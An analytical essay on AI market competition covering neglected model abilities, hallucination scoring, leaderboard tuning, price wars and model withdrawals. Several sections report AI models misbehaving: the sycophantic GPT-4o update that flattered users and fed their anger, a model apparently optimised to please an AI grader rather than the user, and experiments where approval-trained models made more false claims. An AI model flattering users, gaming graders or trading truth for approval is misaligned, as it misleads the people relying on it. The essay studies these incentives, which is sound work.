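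An invented example includes both effects. A company has 100 people to tune its next model, and each works on either coding or writing. The model's score in an ability is

b + 5√n

where n is the number of people working on that ability and b is a base score from the general training that both abilities share. The old model had a base of 40, and the company put 50 people on each ability. The new one has a base of 45, but customers now follow an index that gives coding three times the weight of writing.

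| Model | Coding | Writing | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 50 people on each | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| New, 50 people on each | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| New, 90 on coding and 10 on writing | 92.4 | 60.8 | 84.5 |

The last row shows the split that gives the highest index. The index rises by nine points while writing falls by almost fifteen, even though the shared base improved. Writing would have stayed level only if the base had risen to nearly 60. Whether a neglected ability gets worse therefore depends on how fast general progress raises all abilities.

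### Worse writing from a stronger model

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar case at a town hall for developers in January 2026, when someone asked him about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had decided, for good reason, to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and added that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

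Altman had little reason to invent a fault in his own product, so his admission is good evidence that the neglect was real, though it doesn't show how large the fall was. He was also comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5, not with the version just before it, and OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.5 partly for its writing when it released the model in February 2025. Altman hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. He also expected future models to be mostly general-purpose, and thought that even models made for coding should write well. If OpenAI follows that plan, it won't use the remedy of separate workers for separate tasks.

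A similar complaint came up with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. It scored five points above GPT-6 Astra and ranked second on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But Altman acknowledged on its release that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that most of the feedback was negative. He found the model excellent at very hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was gone. It also seemed to him very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

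This is one blogger's judgement, but the multitask theory would predict this pattern if grades are the reward. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promotes professional documents, coding, computer use and efficiency, which businesses pay for. Artificial Analysis's main index likewise combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The firm now has a separate benchmark for how models communicate, covering 30 personality traits, so companies will at least be able to compare models on this.

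### Why some models guess so much

Admitting ignorance when unsure is another ability that ordinary tests neglect. If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so the model should always guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this grading encourages models and the companies training them to attempt every question. Its own test of factual knowledge deducts a point for each wrong answer. A guess then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing helps only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

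The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. A model that admits ignorance every time it doesn't know would score zero. In November 2026 the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

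A low rate doesn't by itself make a model more useful. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the test, at 79 percent, and the best score after the penalty for wrong answers, at 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it doesn't get right. It scores well because it knows more of the answers.

Suppose one model can answer 75 of 100 questions correctly and another can answer 50. On the remaining questions, the first gives a wrong answer 59 percent of the time and the second 4 percent, which are their hallucination rates. The first therefore gives about 15 wrong answers and the second gives 2. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the first model is better, by about 60 points to 48. The second is better if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does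 good. Someone answering pub quiz questions and someone checking a drug dose should therefore choose different models, though both might look up the same accuracy score.

A company can improve an ability like this quickly, as Google did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, and the Gemini 4 models brought it down to 4 percent. Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. The published score may have encouraged Google, but OpenAI could see the same score and still released a model that guesses a lot. Its customers may not mind, because a programmer can run doubtful code to find out whether it works, and would often prefer an attempt to a refusal.

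### The update that flattered people

Companies also train models on what users say they like, which can reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

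In this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the good results, and it chose to rely on the results. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

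OpenAI's flattering update is the best evidence that competing for approval can make answers worse, because it involved a real product with about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI didn't mention rivals in its account, but it said that users' reaction decided the release, and a company that depends on keeping users will usually care about their reaction. The episode is less useful as evidence about accuracy, since OpenAI published no figures for how often the flattering version was wrong. OpenAI also withdrew the update after only a few days and promised to block future releases over similar problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

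### Tuning for a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by user approval. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests between 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

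Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because every score includes some luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about plus or minus 20 points. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, a company that entered 27 identical copies and kept the best would gain about 20 points by luck alone, until further votes removed the advantage. The gain can be larger in practice because real versions differ. For example, two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097.

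These effects make the ranking less reliable without changing any model. A second experiment bears more directly on which abilities improve. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of data from the Arena. They tested each version on hard questions from Arena users, and another AI model judged its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

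| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate doubled, while the exam score fell by 0.6 points, too little to show that the model got worse at anything. The version with less Arena data did slightly worse on the exam than the one with more. The experiment does show that a company can climb far up the leaderboard without improving its model more broadly. This is partly because people repeat questions, and 7.3 percent of December's questions appeared again word for word in January.

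Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Cohere had also complained to the Arena about how rarely its models appeared. They say so in the paper. Their controlled experiments don't depend on whether the site treated Cohere fairly.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested more directly whether competition makes models less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two texts at a time and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning texts, and in one method also on the audience's stated reasons. GPT-4o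 checked the results for false claims.

The table gives the results for the method that included the audience's reasons. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50 percent.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
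| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases. The study's best-known figure, a 189 percent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent on social media. But models didn't always win by being dishonest. Llama became more truthful on the same task while winning more often, and Qwen's sales pitches became less truthful but hardly sold better.

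A simulated audience may not behave like a real one, so El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, close to what the simulation predicted. In all of these tests, the audience could not check claims before choosing. Programmers can check code by running it, so competition for their business should reward honesty more than competition for votes or clicks does. The experiment is about companies that use AI to sell other things, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy.

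### When users prefer the old model

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, angry users got OpenAI to bring the weaker model back. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the backlash to the new model's colder personality. Altman told journalists at a dinner that the company had "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". Platformer, which attended, reports that OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with a better model and hadn't considered how attached people were to the old one.

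OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version of GPT-4o in April, so the protesters were defending a milder one and probably weren't just asking for flattery. Some of them probably missed a warmth or a way of writing that no major index measured, and Altman's later admission about GPT-5.2 suggests that such complaints can be correct. Others may have liked being agreed with. An experiment could help separate the two groups by showing people unlabelled answers from both models and asking which they prefer, then telling them which answers were accurate and asking again. Those who still preferred GPT-4o would value something other than agreement with their own mistakes.

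Users also differ. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had conceded in April that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million people. If so, replacing a model will make ChatGPT worse for some users, however good the new one is. A company can avoid this by keeping the old model available, but it then has to pay to run both.

### Why chatbots might decay as platforms did

So far the neglect has been a side effect of chasing customers. A more pessimistic argument is that companies will make their products worse on purpose once customers can't easily leave. The writer Cory Doctorow called this process "enshittification" and described its stages in a 2023 essay on TikTok. A platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until they depend on it. It then makes the service worse for them to attract business customers, such as advertisers and merchants. Once these businesses also depend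 on it, it makes the service worse for both groups and keeps the money for itself.

Amazon is Rock's main example. He and his colleagues found that a quarter of the results on the first page of an Amazon search were adverts, and that the most-clicked adverts were often 17 percent more expensive than the ordinary results and a third less relevant. Rock uses the term attention rents for the profits a platform earns because it controls what people look at. Shoppers click 14 times on average before they buy, and each click is another chance to show them an advert. A chatbot that finds what a shopper wants in two clicks removes most of those chances, so an advertising business has a reason to make the chatbot less direct.

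Owners know that adverts have a drawback for them. Meta's internal documents, disclosed in court, showed that adverts reduced the time people spent on its platforms by about 7 percent, but Meta still shows them. The judge in that case attributed the amount of advertising to ordinary market forces and wasn't persuaded that it had made the service worse overall.

Search engines could get worse without their owners choosing to make them worse. Zuckerman points out in Prospect that the algorithms behind Google and Bing improved while the results got worse, because marketers filled the web with pages designed to rank highly. Such marketers now sell courses on how to influence chatbots. Rock expects marketers to post fake praise in the forums and reviews that chatbots draw their recommendations from. A more capable model might be better at spotting this, but marketers can use better models too.

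So the argument for decay can hold without any model losing capability, as long as the company gains more from making answers worse than it loses when people leave, as with hidden cuts in quality. Suppose a free chatbot earns $1 a month from each user and 4 percent of users leave every month. The average user stays 25 months and brings in $25, ignoring interest. Adding paid suggestions to the answers raises income to $1.20 a month. If 4.4 percent of users now leave each month, a user brings in $27.27, and the change pays. If 5 percent leave, a user brings in $24, and it doesn't. In general, making answers worse pays when it raises monthly income by a larger percentage than it raises the rate at which people leave.

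Better answers can also make money. Rock cites Amazon's estimate that its shopping chatbot, Rufus, added $10 billion in sales, and that shoppers who used it were 60 percent more likely to buy something. Some of them had probably already decided to buy, so Rufus may have had a smaller effect than that. But a company that takes a share of each sale has a reason to help people find what they want.

### Who is free to leave

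Doctorow's mechanism works only on customers who are locked in, and AI companies' customers vary widely in how locked in they are. Developers on OpenRouter switch within weeks, so a company that made its model worse for them would lose them before it could profit from the change.

Businesses that build products on a model find it harder to switch developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a business that learns the strengths and failings of one developer's model by using it. That experience makes the developer's next model cheaper to adapt than a rival's. When this learning effect is weak, the developer charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When the effect is stronger, the developer keeps the fee high but shares less of the technical information that would also help the customer adapt a rival's model. When it is very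 strong, the developer charges a low fee at first, because a customer who gains experience with the model will stay and pay later.

That last strategy resembles Doctorow's first stage, in which a generous offer creates dependence. But Xu and colleagues hold the model's quality fixed, so their theory is about fees and access and can't show that a developer would let the model get worse. They also don't measure how often businesses switch. One of their examples, the programming tool Cursor, uses models from several developers, which should make it easier to drop any one of them. Many of Microsoft's Azure customers, by contrast, used only one model, though some may have been satisfied with it.

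The evidence on consumers is thinner and mixed. They can leave a chatbot much more easily than users can leave the platforms Doctorow had in mind. Leaving Facebook means leaving friends behind, but a chatbot works just as well if nobody else in the family uses it. Subscribers did leave Anthropic when Claude Code got worse in 2026. But a chatbot with a record of years of conversations is more useful than a new one without it, and people can become attached to a particular personality. The GPT-4o protest showed how strong that attachment can be, and also that users can push back.

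Free users seem the most exposed to decay. They are the natural audience for adverts, they tend to keep the default they are given, and many of their questions have answers they can't easily check. Programmers are better off in all three respects. Rock proposes interoperability as a remedy, which would let people move their data from one chatbot to another. Xu and colleagues' theory supports this for businesses, since it implies that a developer finds it harder to keep a customer that can apply its experience to a rival's model.

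## Whether price pressure can stop or reverse progress

When customers can easily switch, companies have to keep prices low, which leaves less money for training the next model. If prices fall far enough, competition could remove the profits that pay for better models, or the hope of profits that leads companies to invest in them. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether competition harms research in this way.

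### Profit as a source of money and as a reward

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with some power over prices do more for progress than the small, evenly matched competitors of economics textbooks. The large firms have profits to spend on research and can expect a new product to earn more before anyone copies it. He compared patents and similar restrictions to brakes, which allow cars to go faster, and thought they could speed up progress in the long run.

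In a Bertrand price war, two firms with identical models have no profits left to pay for a successor, and investors won't fund one if they expect the rival to match it immediately. By Schumpeter's argument, two close leaders in a price war should therefore invest less than one leader with a secure position. A cheap follower further weakens the incentive to invest by shortening the time in which a new model earns a profit.

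### Why a monopolist may care less about improving

Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He argued that a firm in a competitive market gains more from an invention than a monopolist would, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it was already earning, while the competitive firm has no such profits to lose.

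Suppose customers buy 100 − p million units of AI use at a price of p dollars per unit, and an invention cuts the running cost from $60 to $40 per unit. A monopolist would lower its price from $80 to $70. In a competitive market, the price starts at $60, and the inventor can win every customer by charging slightly less. The table shows profits in millions of dollars over the life of the invention.

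| Who invents | Profit before | Profit after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 400 | 900 | 500 |
| Firm in a competitive market | 0 | 800 | 800 |

If the research costs $600 million, only the firm in the competitive market will do it. Even that firm has too little incentive, because the invention would be worth $1,000 million to customers if they could buy at the new production cost.

By Arrow's argument, two close leaders have strong reasons to improve their models, because a price war has left them little profit to lose. A follower that charges less also gives a leader more reason to improve, because it reduces the profits on the leader's old model. But Arrow assumed that nobody could copy the invention. If a rival copies it halfway through its life, the inventor earns about $400 million, too little to justify spending the $600 million.

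Schumpeter and Arrow can both be right because low profits before an invention encourage research and low profits after it discourage research. A price war that everyone expects to continue lowers profits both before and after an invention.

### Close leaders and cheap followers

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) combined the two arguments in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*. In their theory, each industry has two firms that are either level or one step apart. When one firm is ahead, it earns a profit and the other earns nothing. Level firms each earn half the leader's profit if they cooperate fully on price, and nothing if they undercut each other until price equals cost (Bertrand competition). If the leader advanced another step, the follower would immediately copy its previous technology and remain only one step behind, so the leader stops investing until the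 follower catches up.

If interest is negligible and research costs half the square of the effort, the efforts are

n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2Δπ)

n₋₁ = −(h + n₀) + √(h² + n₀² + 2π)

n₀ is the effort of each level firm and n₋₁ is the effort of a follower, both measured as the rate of success per year. Followers also catch up through free copying at rate h per year. Δ is the strength of competition, equal to one minus the ratio of a level firm's profit to π. The table uses invented values of π = 0.3 and h = 0.2.

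| Profit of a level firm, as a share of a leader's | Effort of level firms | Effort of a follower | Time spent level | Frontier steps per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 40% | 3.04 |
| 33% | 0.46 | 0.26 | 33% | 3.08 |
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% | 3.00 |

Fiercer competition reduces what firms earn when they are level. Two level leaders therefore put more effort into research, while a follower puts in less because catching up is worth less. The frontier advances only when firms are level, and fierce competition makes them spend less time level. Progress therefore rises with competition and then falls, which gives the inverted U. In this example, however, the curve is almost flat, so a price war changes who does the research far more than it changes the total.

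The speed of copying matters more. When level firms earn no profit, the frontier advances 3.0 steps a decade if free copying takes five years on average, 3.5 if it takes one year, and 2.5 if it takes six months. Faster copying helps at first because it brings firms level again sooner, but very fast copying makes a lead too short to be worth much. The exact turning point depends on the invented numbers.

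Aghion and colleagues found the inverted U in British data from 1973 to 1994, where patenting first rose and then fell as profit margins narrowed. Aamir Hashmi (2013) looked for it in American manufacturing and found only a mild decline in patenting as competition increased. Neither study covers an industry much like AI, and the theory fits AI badly in one respect, since AI companies that are ahead keep investing.

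### Why the race may invest too little

Competing firms may keep investing and still invest less than would be best for everyone. When a company improves its model, it takes some profit from rivals, which gives it too much incentive to invest. It also gives customers benefits it can't charge them for, which gives it too little. Zhang and colleagues compare the two effects with the formula

B / U = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

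The company has 27 percent of the market (s), and open-weight models and other outside options have 19 percent (s₀). At these shares, the profit the company takes from rivals (B) is 0.74 times the benefit to customers that it can't charge for (U), so its incentive to invest is too small.

Suppose an improvement would earn its developer $150 million, give customers another $100 million in benefits they don't pay for, and cost rivals $74 million. It would then be worth $176 million to everyone together, 17 percent more than to the developer alone. If it costs $160 million to develop, the developer won't go ahead, even though the total benefit would exceed the development cost.

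The shortfall comes from customers who would otherwise use an open-weight model at cost. When they switch to a better model, they benefit and no rival loses profit. The ratio drops to 0.51 if we account for how much open-weight models caught up between early 2024 and spring 2026, since more customers then have that alternative.

The result assumes a market with three equally large developers, each charging the price that maximises its profit given the others' prices. It also assumes that customers who leave one model move to the alternatives in proportion to market share, and that rivals don't change their own investment in response. Dropping the pricing assumption and using other estimates of profit margins and price sensitivity gives ratios from 0.15 to 0.89, all below one. The calculation leaves out accidents and misuse, so it doesn't show that faster development would be better with those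 included.

Zhang and colleagues check the assumption about rivals with a simulation in which two developers decide each month whether to release a new version. If a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's yearly revenue, each developer releases four times a year. They would release three times a year if they colluded, and six to twelve times would be best for everyone. The simulation assumes that the technology advances at a fixed rate, so it shows only how quickly buyers get the improvements.

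The calculations also suggest that competition could make one developer give up while the others continue. A developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead of its rivals raises its share from 27 to 46 percent, and one that falls 0.3 behind drops to 14 percent. Because a lead increases share so much, the developer that is ahead invests enough to keep pace with the frontier, while the one behind invests almost nothing.

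### What pays for research now

In Schumpeter's theory, profits fund research. The other theories assume that money is available whenever research is worth doing. OpenAI made no profit in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on press reports of its accounts. Investors covered the difference because they expected profits later. A price war can therefore threaten research just by lowering the profits investors expect.

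Ara Kharazian, the Ramp economist who said the price war was hurting both companies' ability to profit, thinks some investors have misjudged this. Nolan reports him saying that AI optimists expect better models to cost more because they provide more value, whereas ordinary technology reaches the market by getting cheaper.

Lower prices needn't mean lower profits. Suppose a company charges $10 for usage that costs $4 to provide. If it cuts the price to $6, its profit on that usage drops from $6 to $2. To keep its total profit the same, it has to sell three times as much usage, which means customers spend 80 percent more. If the running cost also falls by 40 percent, usage has to rise by only two thirds, and total spending stays the same. Rising AI spending, which Mills presents as a sign that price cuts can lift revenue for everyone, therefore isn't enough to show that profits haven't fallen.

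Margins matter a great deal because models lose their market quickly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that to earn back its development cost, a frontier version with a 60 percent margin must reach a yearly sales rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost about a month after launch. By the same formula, a 30 percent margin would double the requirement to about 5 to 6 times.

Anthropic's accounts, which it filed to prepare for a public share sale, give the most detailed view of a company in this position. They show its only operating profit in seven quarters, followed by a return to losses. The table combines figures from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

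| 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power bought at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and on $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin excludes the donation charges and share-based pay. A company that has to rent extra computers at high prices probably has more customers than it has the capacity to serve.

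Anthropic said that lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, slightly more than the operating loss. But customers would have bought less at higher prices, so Anthropic might still have made an operating loss without the cuts. The figure probably understates the effect of the price war, because the cheaper Opus 5.5 came out only eight days before the quarter ended.

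Sales can also slow for reasons other than price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slowdown partly to a period when its models were less impressive than OpenAI's. Azhar's *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. Some of that is Anthropic moving its own customers to newer versions, but it still means the company depends heavily on having new models to sell, so cutting research would be a dangerous way to save money.

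For now it doesn't need to. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. By the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. Williams (2026) found in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that only two companies outside banking had held more cash at the end of June.

The danger comes from Anthropic's spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due by September 2027. From October 2027 through 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic can afford a bad year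 but not several years without growth, and it warns investors in its prospectus that revenue may not grow at all.

These contracts also make research harder to cut. If customers bought less than Anthropic expects, it would still have to pay for the chips, and it could use the idle ones to train models as long as it could pay its bills.

*Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, from the research firm Forrester, predicted a milder outcome, in which public investors would push Anthropic to make Claude Code cheaper to run instead of more capable. But Opus 5.5 shows that a company can lower running costs and improve capability at the same time.

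### Capability during the price war

The best models kept improving throughout. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on its capability index, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

The record was about 137 in September 2024. At Epoch's estimated rate of 14 points a year, it would have reached about 167 by November 2026. The actual score was roughly half a year ahead of that trend, with no sign of a slowdown.

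This evidence can't show whether price pressure will slow progress later. Companies had planned and paid for much of the work behind these models before the price cuts affected their finances. If the cuts reduced research spending in late 2026, the effect would appear in models released in 2027 or 2028. Progress may also get cheaper. Rijo quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If it did, the same research budget would buy more progress.

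### What a reversal would require

When progress slows, the next model arrives later or improves less, but buyers can still use the best existing one. The public frontier falls only if a company withdraws the best model on sale and no other company sells an equally good one. In November 2026, two companies had models with almost the same score, so neither could have lowered the public frontier alone.

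Safety problems and government orders can force a company to withdraw a model that makes money. Price pressure leads to a withdrawal only if the model no longer earns its keep. The company has already spent the training cost and can't get it back by stopping sales, so it should keep selling as long as

(p − c) × q > F

Here p is the price per unit of use, c is the cost of providing that unit, q is the amount customers use, and F is the fixed cost of maintaining the service. The cost c includes what the same chips could earn by running another model. A chip shortage therefore raises c, so a large, slow model can be at risk in a boom as well as a slump.

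Companies routinely withdraw models. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical version stays available for 16 months. By then nearly all of its customers have moved to better models, so withdrawing it doesn't lower the capability of the best models available to the public.

### Concorde

Air travel is a clear case of a public frontier that fell. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at about 2,180 kilometres an hour, more than twice as fast as an ordinary airliner, and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. More than twenty years after British Airways and Air France retired it, passengers still can't buy that speed, although military jets have kept flying as fast.

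Concorde was expensive to run. It burned roughly as much fuel on an Atlantic crossing as a jumbo jet with about four times as many passengers. A return ticket cost around $12,000 near the end, and few people would pay that to save a few hours. Because supersonic planes make a loud boom, the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land, which ruled out many routes. Only 14 Concordes flew for the two airlines.

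British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde for years because the British and French governments had paid to develop it. But these profits were far too small to pay for developing a successor, so nobody built one. A Concorde crashed in 2000, demand for air travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001, and Airbus decided to stop supporting the ageing planes.

Low demand for the fastest planes first stopped progress in speed. Top speeds then fell because the old planes needed maintenance that became harder to justify every year. Model weights don't age in this way, so if AI companies could no longer pay for better models, the frontier would most likely stand still.

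### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 30 and 15 times its prices for GPT-4o. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and said that OpenAI had run out of graphics chips. The company warned at launch that it might not keep the model in its API.

In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July. OpenAI said the new model performed as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost. GPT-4.1 scored nearly 27 percentage points higher than GPT-4.5 on a test of fixing real software bugs, but about three points lower on GPQA Diamond, the science exam.

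OpenAI didn't publish how many developers used GPT-4.5, but the demand estimates from OpenRouter suggest very few did. For typical use, it cost about 27 times as much as GPT-4.1. To win an equal share of tokens, it would have needed a capability lead of 0.8 to 2.5 standard deviations, or roughly ten months to two and a half years of progress at the frontier. It had no lead of that size, and it was worse at the programming work that many developers were paying for.

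The withdrawal of GPT-4.5 didn't lower the public frontier on an overall index, since OpenAI was already selling the more capable o3. But some abilities got worse for developers. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual recall, compared with 49 percent for o3. Some people also preferred GPT-4.5's prose, and Altman later admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote worse. An ability that few customers will pay extra for can therefore get worse even while the overall score rises.

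| | Concorde | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | About four times the fuel per passenger of a jumbo jet | Not published; priced at 15 to 30 times GPT-4o |
| Demand at the top | Too little to pay for a successor | Probably very small at that price |
| Best alternative when it was withdrawn | Airliners less than half as fast | Cheaper models that were better at most tasks |
| Cost of bringing it back | A new aircraft programme, with factories, suppliers and safety approval | Enough chips to run the stored weights |

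The last difference matters most. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a company can keep a withdrawn model for almost nothing. OpenAI went on offering GPT-4.5 to some ChatGPT subscribers after removing it from the API. If enough developers had been willing to pay, OpenAI could have returned it to the API without training anything. Bringing back passenger flights at Concorde's speed would take years and billions of dollars, even though engineers know how to do it.

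### What a funding collapse would undo

In the most severe case, investors would stop paying for AI research altogether. Open-weight models would limit the loss of capability, since nobody can recall the copies. In spring 2026, the best open-weight model was 0.39 standard deviations behind the frontier. If every closed model had disappeared then, the best remaining model would have been about as good as the frontier models of four or five months earlier.

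Even that fall is unlikely. A bankrupt company's weights would be among its most valuable assets, and a buyer who got them cheaply would need only enough revenue to cover the cost of running the model. A collapse would also leave many chips idle, which would make models cheaper to run. Some developers would survive, such as Google, which can pay for AI research from its advertising business. With fewer competitors, prices would probably recover, and the survivors would have more to spend.

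Published methods make it easier to recover lost capability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory that could afford only a tenth of the computing used to train today's best model could match that model in a little over two years. It might take longer, because the same loss of funding would also cut research into better methods. Leading companies also publish much less about their methods than they used to, though their staff would take much of that knowledge to new employers.

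Free products would be less protected from decline than frontier models. Zhang and colleagues, using figures compiled by Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent $8 billion in 2025 on computing for answers, including about $3.5 billion for people who paid nothing. A company that had lost its investors could save that money immediately by giving free users a smaller model, shorter answers or no access. The typical user's model could then get much worse even if the best model stayed on sale.

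A collapse that lasted many years would do more harm. Companies expect their chips to last five or six years and would need revenue to replace them. Models would also grow more out of date unless someone paid to update them or connect them to a search engine. But these losses would come slowly, and a company could reverse them without rediscovering how to build the models.
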